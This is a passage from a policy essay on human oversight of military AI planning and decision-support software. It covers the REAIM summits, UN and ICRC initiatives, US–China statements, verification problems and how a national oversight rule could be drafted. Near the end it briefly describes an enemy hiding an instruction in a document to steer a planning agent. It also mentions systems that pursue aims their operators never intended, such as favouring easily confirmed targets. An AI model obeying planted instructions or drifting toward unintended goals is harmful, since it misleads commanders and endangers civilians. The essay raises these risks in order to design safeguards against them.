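The declaration is voluntary, and each state decides which of its applications are high-consequence. It also doesn't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. The February 2023 version included a commitment to human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, but the final text dropped it. The American vote at the UN in 2025 raises doubts about how actively the United States will promote even its own voluntary standards.

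### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea, which lead the General Assembly resolution, also started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and their outcomes are not binding.

| Summit | Outcome | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
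| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Recommendations to governments | 35 states, including neither the United States nor China |

The Blueprint asked states to keep people appropriately involved in the development and use of military AI, including software that only advises. The recommendations from A Coruña call on governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that about 80 states attended, so fewer than half of them signed.

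The fall from 61 signatories to 35 is a poor sign for voluntary standards, which depend on wide support. Governments may not have changed their minds about human responsibility, since a state may refuse to sign for reasons largely unrelated to the text, such as a general dislike of international commitments. Still, the United States and China, which spend the most on their armed forces, signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

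### The ICRC and the UN's research institute

On 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference ended, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed a UN Security Council debate on conflict resolution and technological change. She called for the "conduct of hostilities" to stay within human control, whichever "weapon, technology or method of war" a force uses (ICRC, 2026). The words "technology" and "method" extend the principle beyond weapons, and a targeting process built around software could be a method of war. But "conduct of hostilities" refers to how forces fight, so the principle does not cover a government's decision to go to war. The ICRC can't make rules for states, and a speech in an open debate does not bind the Council.

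The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all helped pay for it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Russia and the United States did so even though they had voted against the General Assembly's resolution months earlier. A research centre is easier to support than a negotiation, since it cannot impose duties on the countries that fund it.

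UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced that UNIDIR would open a forum on military AI on 22 October for governments, companies and researchers. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) lists three areas of work: voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI; a dictionary of terms such as "autonomy" and "safety", which different groups use differently; and the misuse of AI by armed groups, including to plan operations.

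None of this deals directly with how a commander should review a recommendation. The company guidelines could help indirectly if they recommended that developers show the age of the data or the options a program had discarded. A shared dictionary would also be useful because officials often disagree about what "in the loop" means. Geiss told reporters that AI is entering so many tasks, including early warning and reconnaissance, that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

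### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI outside these forums. In September 2026 the American government proposed a "notification mechanism" for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said there was agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control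 of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement is much broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Military decisions made with AI" would include choosing a campaign plan or approving a list of targets. But "involved" is as vague here as "involvement" is in the 2022 nuclear statement. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to any particular meaning, and a future official could say the leaders never agreed to it. China's written phrase about human control is harder to deny but too general to give much help to an officer or an inspector.

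### A new process, a wider one or none

Bruun and colleagues observed that international work on AI and security broadened and deepened during 2025. States now have many forums for discussing decision support, but none is responsible for regulating it. Blanchard and Bruun, writing mainly about targeting software, set out three ways to respond.

States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent more than ten years on how people work with automated targeting, and starting again elsewhere would waste some of that knowledge. However, the talks would have to either cover only the software closest to weapons, such as programs that rank targets, or take on logistics, forecasting and campaign planning too. Blanchard and Bruun expect the wider discussion to become superficial or very slow. The group's neutrality about technology is another drawback, because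 lessons from AI in hospitals and police forces might never reach it. Expanding the talks has also been less practical since November, because the group has until 2028 to agree on weapons alone and Russia resisted even the word "negotiate".

A separate process could draw on those lessons and consider every kind of AI advice to the military. States could create it within the General Assembly's work on military AI or the REAIM summits, or as a working group beside the existing weapons talks. They would first have to agree on whether it covers all decision support or only high-risk uses, and reaching that agreement could take years.

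Two processes might also produce conflicting rules. For example, the Patriot could come under both because it has manual and automatic modes. If one set of rules were less strict, a force would have a reason to describe the system so that those rules applied. Blanchard and Bruun suggest exchanging findings between the two processes to avoid this.

The remaining choice is to have no specific process for decision support and let general work on military AI influence it. This is the most flexible approach and suits governments that think existing law is enough or oppose global rules on principle, but its results are likely to stay general. For example, a resolution on responsible use in every military task won't specify whether a staff must record the options its software discarded.

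Blanchard and Bruun think the facts could justify any of the three options and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states at least consider a dedicated process. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy favour a more ambitious approach, arguing in the centre's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that the June exchanges could grow into one consolidated forum for military AI and related issues. They accept that this will be difficult because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

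A forum's voting rules matter as much as the subject of its talks. Løvold concludes from the November result that states wanting rules on AI weapons must now look outside the Geneva convention. The General Assembly can start a process by majority vote, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how large that majority can be. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the United States, Russia, China and Israel all stayed out, it would not apply to much of the software that has caused concern. A consensus forum keeps those states in the talks but lets any of them block an agreement.

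The General Assembly's discussions look like the best available starting point for rules on planning software. They already cover AI that gives advice as well as AI in weapons, and no single state can end them. But they have not yet produced anything a headquarters would have to follow.

### Checking how software is used

Any agreement on decision support would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missile launchers but can't tell from software code how officers use the software. Two headquarters might run identical systems, with officers at one spending half an hour on each recommendation and looking at other sources, while officers at the other approve each one in 20 seconds.

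Computer logs would record how long each screen stayed open, but not whether the officer thought about what was on it. They would also reveal the force's targets and intelligence sources, so governments are unlikely to show them to rivals. A force could change the software's settings after the inspectors left, and officers could plan with general chatbots that no inspector had listed.

A state that gives its officers time to question a recommendation may worry that its enemy does not. This is a serious objection to international rules that would slow an armed force down, but a much weaker one to rules that would barely slow it, such as a duty to publish which official approves planning systems and what training their users receive. Other governments could check at least the published information.

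States have also agreed to laws of war that are hard to verify. Neither Article 57's duty to verify targets nor the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has inspectors. Evidence of a breach usually comes afterwards, from wreckage, witnesses, leaked documents and official inquiries. An inquiry into planning software would also need the force's own records.

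## How an oversight requirement for planning systems could be written

A government can write an oversight requirement for its own forces without waiting for a treaty. It has to settle which systems the rule covers, who decides, what that person must know, how much time they get, which alternatives they are given, what the staff record, and who checks afterwards. Reformers have published detailed proposals on records and accountability but say much less about time and alternatives.

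### Which systems the rule covers

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the American think tank IAPS, want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to software that only advises. They describe the problem broadly enough to include software that gives commanders "ranked courses of action", but the accountability they propose applies only to AI used for "target generation or lethal force recommendations". A tool that drafts a campaign without naming targets might escape it, as it might escape Senator Gillibrand's bill.

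*Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines decision-support systems much more broadly, as software that uses AI tools to "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". That describes the products on sale reasonably well, but as a legal test it would cover most of the AI in a headquarters.

Drafters could instead define the requirement's scope by the kind of decision being made. The ICRC urges states to keep human control and judgement in every decision that could endanger the lives or dignity of people affected by war. The requirement would then cover a general chatbot when an officer uses it to plan an attack, but not when the officer uses it to write a leave roster. Most wartime decisions pose some risk to life, so the rule needs lighter and stricter tiers.

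*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) suggests a good dividing line, giving extra scrutiny to software that makes predictions unless those predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. Software that predicts whether a government will surrender would get the extra scrutiny, unlike software that predicts where a missile will land. The paper also cites research showing that few military models without a basis in physics have been adequately validated.

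A workable rule would cover software that proposes, ranks or removes options for using force or committing troops to a campaign. The strictest tier of oversight would apply when the software's output depends on predicting how people will behave.

### Who decides and who prepares the decision

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make a "specific individual in the chain of command" accountable for each engagement. This suits a single strike, but a campaign may contain thousands of engagements, and the commander chooses the plan before any of them. A planning rule should therefore name the person who chooses the plan.

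The commander usually doesn't select the data or set the weights. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a global commission that the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit, recommends mapping everyone's roles from a system's design to its retirement. In a headquarters, the map could list one officer who is responsible for the age of the data and another who approves the weights. Before the strike on the school in Minab, nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for the age of the data.

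The commission's guiding principles are less careful, because they would leave ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions with "human operators". An operator may be a junior officer who can't retrain the model or order new satellite images. The commission itself warns elsewhere against leaving risks to end-users, who may have "limited capacity to resolve systemic flaws".

### Knowledge, time and alternatives

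In April 2025, four scholars sent the United Nations a call for safeguards on military AI decision-support systems. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025) summarises the call for the public. Dorsey, Bo and colleagues (2025) argue that human control over these systems is often superficial, and want safeguards to ensure that "key legal assessments remain grounded in human(e) judgment". They also ask states to recognise that the software gradually affects how people reason, and to discuss the subject more at the UN.

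A drafter still has to turn these aims into duties. One way would be to require a staff lawyer to write down a proportionality assessment before seeing the software's estimate.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways are more specific about information and would preserve "human-readable chain-of-thought reasoning traces", the text a language model produces on the way to an answer. A reviewer could use a trace to spot a false premise, such as the assumption that a destroyed bridge still exists. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The memo partly addresses this by suggesting that purchasing rules require "faithful" traces and a declaration of any limits. The buyer would still need a way to test faithfulness, such as changing a fact that the trace presents as decisive and checking whether the recommendation changes.

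GC REAIM describes two design techniques that could help. The first uses "defeaters", which are signals from the system, or outside evidence, that give an operator grounds to question an output, such as a warning that an image is a week old. In the second, the software flags "hard choices", where no option is clearly better, and leaves them to a person. Both techniques risk errors of omission, because officers may be less vigilant when no warning appears.

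Reviewers also need to understand the system. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025) advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system. It would also require operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends that senior decision-makers take part in testing the systems they will rely on. Commanders who see a tool fail in an exercise learn things about it that an accuracy figure doesn't show.

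Rosen and Anderson-Samways would have operators "carefully" review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, but an inspector can't measure "carefully". If it means ten minutes at each of four stages, 300 targets need 200 hours of review. A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but an officer could let the time pass without reviewing the target. A better rule would let a headquarters act on only as many recommendations as its reviewers can properly examine. For a campaign plan, the requirement could set a minimum review time of one day and let the commander shorten it by recording a reason.

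The commander also needs real alternatives. The staff should be able to show which options the software discarded and why, and should develop at least one option without the software's help. GC REAIM's list of what to log includes settings, datasets and outputs but doesn't mention discarded options. These might count as outputs, but a drafter should make that explicit.

### Records and later checks

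The commission also recommends incident reports, regular after-action reviews and secure channels for operators to report misuse or malfunctions. It points out that civilian documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's performance and limits, need adapting for classified settings. Commanders would need qualified staff to explain them.

CSET proposes placing a Responsible AI Officer in military units, modelled on existing safety programmes, to document flaws and mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority. Units would also need regular certification. An officer inside the unit sees how people really use the software, but may hesitate to criticise the commander who writes their performance report. Someone outside the unit should therefore run the certification and include planted errors in it.

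### Writing oversight into the purchase

Staff can't examine discarded options if the force has bought software that deletes them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) studied whether the Pentagon's purchasing rules would lead a program office to plan for needs like this.

They devised two hypothetical programs. One combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is a conventional flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes. They traced both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and compared the decisions each program faced with the pathway's rules and related guidance. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

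For the targeting program, only the guidance on testing was explicit. Guidance was partial on human oversight, data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, and management after delivery, meaning that it exists but is not specific enough for programs to apply consistently. The Pentagon's responsible-AI documents call for accountability and human control, but the pathway requires neither an oversight plan nor a fixed review before development begins to verify that people can oversee the system.

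The flight planner didn't have this problem, because its reviewer can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather data.

A single analyst made all the study's ratings, so nobody knows whether another expert would agree. The programs were hypothetical, and the list of documents dates from November 2025, before President Trump ordered new policies in a 2026 memorandum. The study is good evidence of a gap in the written rules, but not of what real program offices do, since some may plan oversight well without an instruction.

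Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway, in which planning documents would have to cover human oversight. For a campaign tool, the documents could require the supplier to keep discarded options, show the date of each source and let staff change the weights. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require a legal review of decision support as a "means or method of warfare". Article 36 leaves open whether decision support counts as one, and this requirement would settle the question for the Pentagon. They also want stress tests in simulated "military ranges" to show how a system might come to pursue aims its operators never intended, for example by favouring targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones.

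### What an approval gate catches

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system for Brazil's armed forces in which a coordinating program divides a request among specialised AI agents. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. Agents at the operational level may propose courses of action, subject to the operational commander's approval, while those at the strategic level may only produce analyses and scenarios. The design is conceptual and has no prototype yet.

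An approval gate would be valuable if an agent tried to do something its user never intended. For example, an enemy might hide an instruction in a document to make an agent recommend moving a ship out of position. The ship would not move until a person approved, and that person might ask why the move was necessary.

The gate doesn't cover the steps before a recommendation reaches it. In the Brazilian design, agents also compare the two sides' forces and identify shortages. If one agent wrongly reports that fuel is short, others may drop every plan that needs a lot of it, and the commander will approve the best of what remains. AutoNorms, a research team that includes Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze, has asked for oversight "throughout the full targeting decision-making spectrum" for similar reasons. Braga and colleagues provide some of this through logs and a chain of evidence for each recommendation,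 but these help only if someone reads them before the options are final.

The plan for testing a prototype includes a useful measure of omissions. Experts would define suitable courses of action, and testers would calculate what share the software found. The plan also measures how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its recommendations, but classes both as "human-oversight cost". A developer trying to reduce that cost would welcome fast approvals and few overrides, but officers who approve everything would also produce those results.

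### One campaign under two rules

In a hypothetical war, missiles are hitting the port that supplies an army, and the theatre commander wants the strikes stopped within 30 days. A planning tool proposes three campaigns and recommends campaign A.

| Option | Campaign | Days | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb the launchers and the bridges used to supply them | 12 | 85% |
| B | Advance along the coast and capture the launch sites | 25 | 78% |
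| C | Blockade the enemy's ports to cut off missile parts | 30 | 55% |

The screen leaves out some important facts. Option A's 85 per cent depends on a forecast that the enemy government will probably stop firing once it has lost half its launchers. The bridges also carry the water main for a city of 400,000 people, but the tool counts only deaths from explosions. The tool also discarded a fourth campaign that would protect the port with an ally's air-defence batteries. It did so because a three-month-old database entry lists the batteries as unavailable, but the ally has since offered them.

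Under a rule that requires only a human in the loop, the commander must approve a campaign before it begins. The commander listens to a 40-minute briefing, asks sensible questions about aircraft losses and approves option A. The rule changes nothing here because it stops the tool from issuing orders by itself, which this tool can't do anyway.

A fuller requirement would give the commander more to work with.

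| What the rule requires | What changes |
|---|---|
| It covers software that proposes campaigns | The rule applies even though the plan names no individual targets |
| A named officer answers for the data | The officer calls the ally and learns that the batteries are available |
| The display shows the main assumptions | The commander sees how much option A depends on the enemy's reaction |
| Civilian harm includes the loss of essential services | The water main appears in the assessment |
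| The staff get a day and draft one option without the tool | They may think of defending the port themselves |
| The staff keep a record, and outsiders review it | Reviewers can later compare the forecast with what happened |

The ranking depends most on the assumption about the enemy. Suppose A has a 95 per cent chance of success if the enemy government stops firing and 45 per cent if it doesn't. The tool estimates the chance of stopping at 80 per cent, so A's overall chance is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 85 per cent. If the chance of stopping is only 50 per cent, A's overall chance falls to 70 per cent, below B's. A ranks above B only when the chance of stopping is above 66 per cent. Probasco and colleagues compare such questions to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, so a commander has good reason to doubt any precise figure.

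The commander might still choose A, perhaps because the army will run out of food in two weeks. But they could then spare the bridge with the water main, or prepare emergency supplies for the city. The fuller requirement could also fail. The data officer might check the batteries against the same outdated database, and a tired staff might draft only a token option.

### Speed, paperwork, spreadsheets and secrecy

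Commanders may object that an enemy who skips these steps will act sooner. For campaign plans, the delay often matters little. If software cuts drafting from a week to an hour, a staff that spends a day on review still finishes almost six days sooner than it would have without the software. The objection is much stronger for fleeting targets. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a target prepares to move, and the only munition available in time has a larger blast radius. There is no time for a day's review, so commanders would have to set limits beforehand on which weapons officers may use and how much civilian risk they may accept. Some targets will escape as a result, and a government that adopts the rule should admit it.

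Another objection is that officers will fill in forms without thinking. This could well happen, particularly if a rule demands a signature at every stage and each officer relies on the previous one's approval. One check by someone with separate information is more useful than several such signatures. Software can keep most of the records automatically, and inspectors can judge a headquarters by how many planted errors its staff catch rather than by how complete its files are.

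Drafters could keep ordinary spreadsheets out of the rule by exempting software whose output a competent user can reproduce from known inputs and visible rules, an approach suggested by the flight planner in Lugo and Davis's study. A fuel calculation would pass this test. A spreadsheet that ranks campaigns by weighted scores would pass too, but the weights could decide a war, so the staff should at least record who chose them. A set of linked spreadsheets that nobody can follow would fail and come under the full rule, even if it contained no AI.

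The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because the records that would show whether oversight works would also reveal targets and sources. Governments can give inspectors and selected legislators security clearance, and publish less sensitive facts, such as who approves systems and how many incidents units report. GC REAIM also proposes a binding agreement between states to prevent military AI incidents, and cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That precedent helps only a little, because a rival can watch ships at sea but not officers using a planning system. The public would have to trust the inspectors, at least during a war. The rule should therefore also require forces to keep the sealed records for decades, so that a later inquiry can examine them.
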